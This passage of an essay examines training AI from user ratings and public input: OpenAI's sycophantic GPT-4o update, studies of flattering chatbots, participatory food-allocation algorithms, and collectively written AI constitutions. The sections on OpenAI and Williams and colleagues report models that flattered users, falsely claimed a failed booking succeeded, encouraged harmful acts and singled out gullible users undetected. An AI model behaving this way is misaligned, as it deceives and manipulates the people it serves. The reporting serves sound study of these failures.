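
A rating ought to be better evidence of what someone wants than a click, because people have to stop and judge before giving one. In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to help train an update to GPT‑4o, the chatbot's language model at the time. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

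### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI explained the incident twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the field's word for excessive agreement or flattery.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions that night |
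| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | First explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Second explanation |

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of its users and added fresher training data.

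Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

The checks before release mostly favoured the update. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the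 users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

### How a slight liking for agreement grows

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was right. The model can take her side, or it can point out how her sister may have felt. The user rates the answer right after reading it, before acting on it, so her rating can reflect how the answer made her feel but not how the advice turned out.

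In an invented example, the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.70 and the agreeable one 0.66, while users approve of 55% of candid answers and 60% of agreeable ones. If ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the candid answer wins:

0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.975, compared with 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.96

If they count equally, the totals are 1.25 and 1.26, and training favours the agreeable answer.

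Training compounds this small advantage over many rounds. If, for simplicity, we ignore the primary signal and assume that each round makes a kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval rate, the odds of an agreeable answer grow by a factor of 60/55, or about 1.09, per round. A model that starts by agreeing half the time will agree about 70% of the time after ten rounds and about 99% after fifty. The company would see average approval rise only from 57.5% to just under 60%, even though the model had almost stopped disagreeing with users.

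### Whether people prefer flattering answers

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Science* published in revised form in 2026. In the *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 language models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the poster that they were not in the wrong.

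They then randomly assigned people to a flattering or an unflattering model. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined that it was theirs. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering model changed their average answers.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
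| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that an AI had written the answer made a difference, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

A 9% difference in ratings is modest, but the example above shows how training could enlarge a difference of that size. Each person saw only one kind of model, so the experiments do not show which kind people would have picked if they had seen them side by side. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, and some who meant to apologise may not have done so.

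The answer may also depend on what the company asks. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one. A company that asked users whether they had learned anything might therefore train a very different model from one that asked whether they liked the answer. However, Lee's summary is second-hand, and participants may have felt that they learned more without actually doing so.

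### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down alone, with other language models playing the users. The main model was Llama‑3‑8B, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

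In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so, and its encouragement became more extreme as training went on.

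Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. A company could easily miss this in its averages. If approval rose from 40% to 90% among the 2% and stayed the same among everyone else, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the update would look like a slight improvement.

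Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence of what training can do with such ratings, but weak evidence of how many real people would give them. OpenAI also combined ratings with other signals, and the reported behaviour of its April model was much milder than that of the models in the study.

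### Praise as a message

A learning system may misinterpret what people mean by a reward. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping on the garden. The quickest route took four steps. Participants watched 24 single moves and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

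Many people praised the dog for any step along the path, even in the wrong direction. With this feedback, a dog that walked straight home would earn 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and its day would end. A dog that paced up and down the path would pass that total on its sixth step and could keep earning. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have rewarded some endless loop like this. They meant "good, that's the way", but a dog that wanted as much praise as possible would never go home.

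In a later experiment, 180 people trained programs that learned from their feedback as they gave it. Some programs treated praise as a message about which action was correct, and people taught them the whole task. Others tried to maximise praise, and they learned to stay on the path but not to enter the house reliably. The people training these programs could see this happening, but they cut back their praise for the intermediate steps no more than people training the other programs did.

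A thumbs-up for a comforting answer could similarly mean "that was kind" or "I needed that today", and hardly anyone who presses the button is asking ChatGPT to agree with everybody more often. Unlike the dog trainers, who knew that they were teaching and what the dog was supposed to learn, a ChatGPT user may just be pleased with an answer.

Russell could reply that OpenAI's mistake was to treat ratings as the goal. In an assistance game, a rating is only evidence of the reward function, so a machine gains nothing from a thumbs-up if it can tell that flattery earned it. This is a good answer to the pacing dog, but with ChatGPT the machine would still have to infer why a user pressed the button. A user who got useful advice and one who got a pleasant falsehood may both press thumbs-up, just as the two travellers took the same fast road.

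### A deliberate signal without a say

Rating an answer is a deliberate act, unlike lingering on a post out of habit, but it did not let users set a standard for the model. They could approve or disapprove of a particular answer, while OpenAI decided whether ratings would count in training, how heavily, and what else would count. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. A user who wanted blunter answers could write custom instructions for her own conversations, but these did not change the default for anyone else.

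OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The version that OpenAI linked to in its first explanation is dated 11 April, about two weeks before the update. Users' combined ratings helped to produce a model that broke this standard, although no user had voted to relax it.

The written rule had not prevented this because OpenAI had no release test for whether the model followed the rule. After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. It also promised fuller announcements and an optional early trial for interested users. Finally, it committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgement. Under this policy, the testers' doubts in April could have stopped the release.

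Written instructions were also the quickest remedy. On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the text the model receives before every conversation, to reduce much of the harm. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer answers that went along with delusions. Such instructions may not eliminate flattery, and OpenAI still went on to restore the old model.

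GPT‑5, which OpenAI released after making these promises, was still sycophantic to some degree, as were the other 10 models in Cheng and colleagues' study, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The study's averages do not show whether OpenAI's changes helped.

### Whether later satisfaction would have been enough

OpenAI initially attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would probably catch some bad advice. A user who lost her savings on a plan ChatGPT had praised would be unlikely to approve of the answer a month later.

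But flattery can also affect the later rating. People who discussed a real conflict with Cheng and colleagues' flattering model came away more certain that they had been right. If the user never calls her sister, she won't find out how an apology would have gone, and she may remember the advice as good. The researchers questioned people straight after the conversation, so they did not measure how long this certainty lasts.

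When users rate a system only after acting on its advice, training can also reward the system for influencing what they do. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot afterwards. The simulated users enjoyed the experience, so the model learned to leave out the dangers and persuade more of them to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. When they trained models over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

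Even a perfect measure of the user's satisfaction would leave out her sister, who doesn't get an apology and doesn't rate the answer. A standard could include her, for example "When a user describes a quarrel, mention how the other person may see it." OpenAI could test whether a model follows that standard, without asking anyone how satisfied they were. Cheng and colleagues similarly checked how often each model mentioned the other person's perspective, and found that the flattering model did so significantly less often.

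## Food deliveries in Pittsburgh: people who build the rule

ChatGPT's users could rate its answers, but OpenAI decided how to use the ratings. At 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, the people an algorithm would affect helped to write it.

Shops and canteens with surplus food call the organisation, a dispatcher picks a charity, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever charity was convenient, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend charities, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips tend to favour charities there, while sending food to poorer areas can mean longer drives.

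Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to settle that trade-off. They worked for a year with three of the organisation's staff, eight people from charities that receive food, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen of the 23 finished every session, including all three staff but only two donors. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they rarely know how it reaches them, and that the organisation had no contact details for them. The charities' staff therefore spoke on their behalf.

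### Two ways to write down a judgement

The researchers chose the factors that the algorithm could consider. They started from earlier interviews about fair allocation with people connected to 412 Food Rescue, reported in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017). They kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. These were travel time, the charity's size, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in the neighbourhood it served, when it last received a donation, how many it had received recently, and whether the food was a common type. They left out charities' addresses and types because these might have biased people's answers.

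Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary charities and said which should get a donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight, β, the participant gave to each factor, x:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

Like the exponential rule in the traveller example, the model allows for random mistakes.

In the next session, participants wrote a rule by hand. They assigned points for each factor, such as 20 for a charity that had received nothing for a month and 10 for one within a 15-minute drive. They tried the rule on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model.

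Going back and forth changed some people's minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small charities and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports a similar shift in another project. People there began by wanting resources near their own homes, but as they compared pairs, they started to wonder whether they should care about poverty elsewhere. Such comparisons partly form the preferences they are supposed to measure.

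Finally, participants saw both models as unlabelled graphs, along with the cases in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new comparisons. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 people with complete figures, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules matched 78%. Learning from choices had a similar advantage in the lottery experiment, but in this study many participants had trained the learned model last, so it also reflected their most recent thinking.

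The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and a learned model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member's written rule favoured poorer areas, while her learned model gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she decided it reflected what mattered in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while comparing cases may bring out the constraints of their work.

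In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 14 people at a university wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Everyone could see a more accurate suggested rule and a running score for their own, but most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when they knew these were less accurate. "The more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic," one said. They did want help with details, such as where to set a threshold. In a later study with 43 people, those who could edit a model's rules understood the model better than those who could only read them.

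This attachment is riskier in medicine than in food deliveries. A patient either has heart disease or doesn't, so a rule that predicts it badly is a bad rule, however sensible it seems. But no data can show how much weight poverty should get in allocating food. When the shelter director's rule didn't match his answers, it differed only from judgements he had already decided not to trust.

### Letting the models vote

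When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the charities that could take it. The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives m − k points to the charity ranked kth out of m. With four charities, first place earns 3 points and last place earns none. Here is an invented example with three models and equal votes.

| Charity | Staff member's model | Volunteer's model | Charity worker's model | Total |
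|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** |
| Shelter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| After-school club | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Care home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The food pantry wins, although only one model ranks it first.

All but one of the Pittsburgh participants thought a person's influence should depend on their role. The average of their proposals gave 46% of the vote to the organisation's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group divided its share equally among its members, so one employee had about 15% of the vote and one donor about 2%. The program then showed a dispatcher the top twelve charities and how each group had ranked them. The dispatcher made the final choice and did not have to follow the ranking. Nearly all the participants liked having a person decide, because the dispatcher might know, for example, that one charity makes peach pies.

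### Effects on deliveries and on trust

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
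| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and made drives slightly shorter. Choosing charities at random would have spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

These results come from a simulation that applied only some of the practical limits the dispatchers faced. They also do not show that participation caused the improvement, because Lee and colleagues did not test a rule written by the staff or the researchers alone. Any rule that favoured charities that had gone a long time without a donation would probably have spread the food more evenly than hurried dispatchers did.

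The evidence about trust comes from interviews, in which every participant said that including different groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. But the interviewers had built the system, and there was no comparison group. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but lost some trust in the organisation when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her.

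The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one employee said, comparing it to customer service, where people speak up only when something has gone wrong. Complaints are a behavioural signal, and they had misled her about what most volunteers wanted.

### Gaining by misreporting

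Suppose the volunteer in the example knows how the others will vote. She wants the shelter to win, and the food pantry is its only serious rival. She therefore lies about her ranking of the other charities, moving the pantry from second place to last and the care home from last to second. The pantry falls to 5 points, the after-school club stays at 5 and the care home gets 2, so the shelter wins with the 6 points it already had.

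If the staff member also tries this by moving the shelter to the bottom of his own ranking, the after-school club wins with 6 points, even though both of them ranked it third in their honest rankings.

Another voting rule would not remove the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Formal procedures in general have this problem, because people know how their input changes the outcome and can use that to work out what to say.

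Lee and colleagues think that participants could hardly benefit from misreporting in their system, though they did not test this. Each participant submits a model, not a ranking, and the same model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. That makes the volunteer's trick impractical, but people could exaggerate instead. Suppose the manager of a pantry in a very poor area thinks that poverty and distance matter equally. If she answers every comparison as if only poverty mattered, her model will rank her own pantry near the top for almost every donation. With 3 votes in 100 she would gain little alone, but other charities in poor areas would have the same reason to exaggerate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy might help to identify careless participants, but it would not identify her, because her false answers would be consistent.

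People can also mislead a system that learns from behaviour, although this usually takes more effort. A charity that wanted to look reliable could accept every donation, but it would have to collect and store food it did not need. *Food Rescue Hero's Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a similar problem that involves no deceit. On busy days, food may go to the charity that always says yes, and what it cannot use often goes to waste. (Food Rescue Hero is the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use.) People who compete for what a system distributes have a reason to mislead it once they know what it learns from, whether that is a ballot or a record of accepted deliveries.

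### One fixed rule for people who disagree

An organisation could combine everyone's weights once and apply the result to every donation, instead of holding a vote each time. People could then read exactly which weights apply. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the weights, the obvious method, can leave a minority with almost no influence. If 60% of voters want to favour large charities and 40% want equally strongly to favour small ones, the average weight on size is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The weight is small but positive, so the larger charity wins every comparison.

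They propose that a group with 40% of the voters should agree with the rule about at least 40% of pairs. To achieve this, they treat each person's weights as an arrow and look for the arrow that minimises the average squared angle to all of them. They call it the angular mean. Suppose the majority cares only about large size, while the minority cares mostly about small size and slightly about poverty, so that their arrows are 170 degrees apart. If size and poverty vary independently and follow the same bell curve, the two methods give these results:

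| Method | Weight on large size | Weight on poverty | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.95 | 0.32 | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 0.37 | 0.93 | 62% | 43% |

The angular mean gives the minority its share by putting most of the weight on poverty, which the majority ignores and the minority barely considers. People who care about size might not see that as a fair compromise.

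Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is proportional over many decisions if the factors are distributed symmetrically enough, but no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within every batch of options. On the Pittsburgh data, all five methods they tested, including the Borda count, easily passed the test for proportionality because the participants' models were so alike. Among subsets of voters chosen because they disagreed more, the angular mean clearly beat the ordinary average and often beat Borda, though a voting method that adapts from batch to batch did best. The agreement among participants at 412 Food Rescue is therefore weak evidence that its procedure would work for a divided community.

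### When none of the options is acceptable

A fair vote does little for someone who objects to every option. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's schools as their example. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. Such algorithms aim to ensure that families don't lose out by ranking schools honestly, which is easier than in a vote because each family cares mainly about its own child's place. By 2018, the schools were still so segregated that the district's board voted to redesign the system.

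Families could not use a ranked list to ask for a better school nearby. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, and objected to a system that pushed children out of their communities to find a good school. Some parents had no car and no bus route to the schools that others ranked first. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. According to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

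Robertson and Salehi would keep preferences. They suggest letting families weigh factors such as distance or language programmes and, citing WeBuildAI, giving them a say in the algorithm's settings. This answers part of the objection, because a volunteer who dislikes where the food goes can change how much poverty counts. That change affects every later donation, whereas choosing between two charities affects only one donation.

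But participants could only weight factors that the researchers had selected. They could give a factor no weight, but they had no formal way to add one. The model only ranked charities, so participants could not use it to propose that the organisation recruit more drivers for distant neighbourhoods or ask donors for less bread. Robertson and Salehi recommend public discussion of which factors to include. Lee and colleagues planned an online system where participants could comment on the factors, and hoped to include the people who eat the food.

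### The tool that dispatchers use now

In July 2024 Food Rescue Hero described a new tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI. The tool removes charities that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are near the donor or have not received food for a while. A dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says it helps staff spread donations to newer and underserved charities. Food Rescue Hero does not mention individual models or a vote. Lee now works at UT Austin, where *Current Projects* still lists the participatory method as research, including work on using it on a larger scale.

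The tool's two main ranking factors are distance and time since the last donation, which the organisation's staff had weighted far more heavily than the others in 2019. The volunteers, donors and charities had given poverty, access to food and every other factor except size roughly equal weight. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity because the data do not cover all the areas where its partners work, so the omission may not have been meant to overrule the other groups. After the launch, it asked dispatchers for feedback and used their answers to improve the tool.

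## Public input to the written rules of language models

The participants in Pittsburgh could set weights for eight factors. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so no short list of factors covers what it should do. Companies instead write its rules in ordinary sentences, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution and uses them directly in training, through a method called Constitutional AI.

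For each request in a database, a grader model compares two possible answers against one principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the one that fits better. These picks then train the chatbot, much as raters' choices do in RLHF. One advantage, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the public can read and debate a list of principles, whereas the choices of paid raters are opaque.

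Anthropic's employees wrote the company's 2023 constitution for its language model, drawing on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried having members of the public write one.

### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

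A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and geography. All had some familiarity with generative AI, because people without it had submitted off-topic statements during the pilots. The instructions told participants that the results of their input would become rules for training a chatbot.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, which is what dividing by the number of statements would give.)

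The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. One rejected statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Another would have barred people with criminal records from using the AI. Anthropic accepts in its blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

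Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the estimated share of group A that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of group B:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.74 and pass. If 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed, it would score only 0.59 and fail, although about 85% of all voters supported it. Since a large majority could lose in this way, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If a religious minority made up a tenth of each group, a statement that all its members rejected and everyone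 else supported would still pass with 0.81.

The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they worried that training might fail with a very different document. This cut-off had little to do with how much agreement a rule ought to have. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the grader. Merging prevented an idea from counting more just because many people had submitted it, but Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. The finished document had 75 principles and the company's own had 58, according to a comparison published by Anthropic (2023).

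About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also focused more on what an AI should do and less on what it should avoid. It left out statements that divided people, such as one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. A chatbot will still get questions about taxes or vaccination that involve this conflict, and the public constitution does not settle how it should answer them.

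### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They had the same data, number of training steps and random seed, so any systematic difference between them should come from the constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a test of general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
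| Correct answers to school maths problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, which come from chess, turn the results of paired comparisons into a rating. A gap of 22 points is small, since it means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call that gap "only just" statistically significant, but they label the measure harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

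The two models differed most clearly on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information to answer it. The model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability. It also declined more often to give political opinions, but was more willing to discuss facts that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

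These results fit the public's emphasis on accessibility and objectivity, but they do not show that the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Anthropic also used its existing database of requests for both models, and now thinks this was probably a mistake. A principle about disabled users, for example, can affect training only if it helps to choose between answers to some of those requests.

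The constitution did not cover some important decisions. Early versions of both models emphasised harmlessness so heavily that one answered "hey" with "I apologize, upon further reflection my previous responses were inappropriate and harmful". The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, without changing any principle. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that meaningful collective control requires attention to every decision of this kind, starting with whether to build the system at all.

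In a policy memo about the experiment, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company claims that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claim about transparency is well founded, because the team published the votes, the code and a long list of its own judgement calls. Accountability is harder to find. Participants had no way to make Anthropic use their constitution, and the Claude that customers were using at the time still relied on the one that employees had written. (Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026.)

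### Inferring rules from rankings

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also consulted about 1,000 people, but asked them to judge chatbot answers rather than write rules or read its existing ones. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI had picked because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each request, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for judging the answers.

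To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI compared their rankings of answers with those of a language model applying the document. Suppose a user asks for a one-sided political speech. If participants rank the speech first and the model ranks a refusal first, the rule may be badly worded, or participants may want a different rule. OpenAI classed proposals to reword a rule as clarifications and proposals to change what it requires as changes of principle.

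On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an uncertain measure of support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences. That training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain the agreement. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would have helped to separate the two explanations.

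OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a language model drafted a change and tested whether rankings based on the new wording came closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and suggested changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each one. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

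Both methods share a problem with inverse reward learning, since several rules can explain the same ranking. Someone who ranks a refusal last may object to refusals in general, or only to the preachy tone of this one. The participants' explanations help narrow this down, but OpenAI did not go back and ask them whether the proposed rules captured what they meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

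After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that participants could not see from single conversations, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. Participants had also judged erotic content without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. These are sensible reasons not to treat the rankings as final, but the company that wrote the rules also picked the requests, interpreted the rankings and decided what to change. It was least likely to accept changes to its top-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override.

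OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already mentioned pilot studies of about the same size. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company writes the document. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version, so employees have something close to a right of revision. Outsiders can fill in feedback forms, criticise the document publicly or take part in surveys. OpenAI reports that it has made many changes because of public feedback, but its staff decide which ones.

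### Agreeing on a word

Huang and colleagues found considerable agreement among their participants, with half of the statements scoring above 0.70. They suggest that public input might therefore bridge partisan divides. But people can agree that an AI should be truthful and still disagree about what that requires.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined 1,500 answers from PRISM, an earlier survey that asked English-speaking online workers to write two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of answers, and no other value appeared as a request in more than 23%. Most of those who wanted truthfulness asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed research, and a few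 wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing.

People who disagree about whether COVID vaccines are safe could all press "agree" on "The AI should be truthful" in a Polis vote, but they would still disagree about how it should answer a question about vaccine safety. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. One principle in the public constitution favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", while another favours the response that least endorses misinformation. A grader applying the first might prefer an answer that gives space to vaccine sceptics, which a grader applying the second might reject. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

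People disagreed on other subjects. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some of them calling the limits censorship. People also attached conditions, such as "unless otherwise asked", which a rater can't express by picking one of two answers.

The percentages are rough, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). The answers were also short and spontaneous, so people who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The evidence that people mean different things by truth is stronger, because it comes from their own words and does not depend on exact counts.

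Learning from choices would not necessarily give these users the truthfulness they asked for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, so a user would have had to know the subject to notice them.

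### Standards for a role

A tutoring program illustrates Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case for negotiated standards. A pupil might want it to write her essay, but that would make it a bad tutor. Her parents, her teachers and the other pupils also have an interest in what a tutor may do, so they would negotiate the standards with her.

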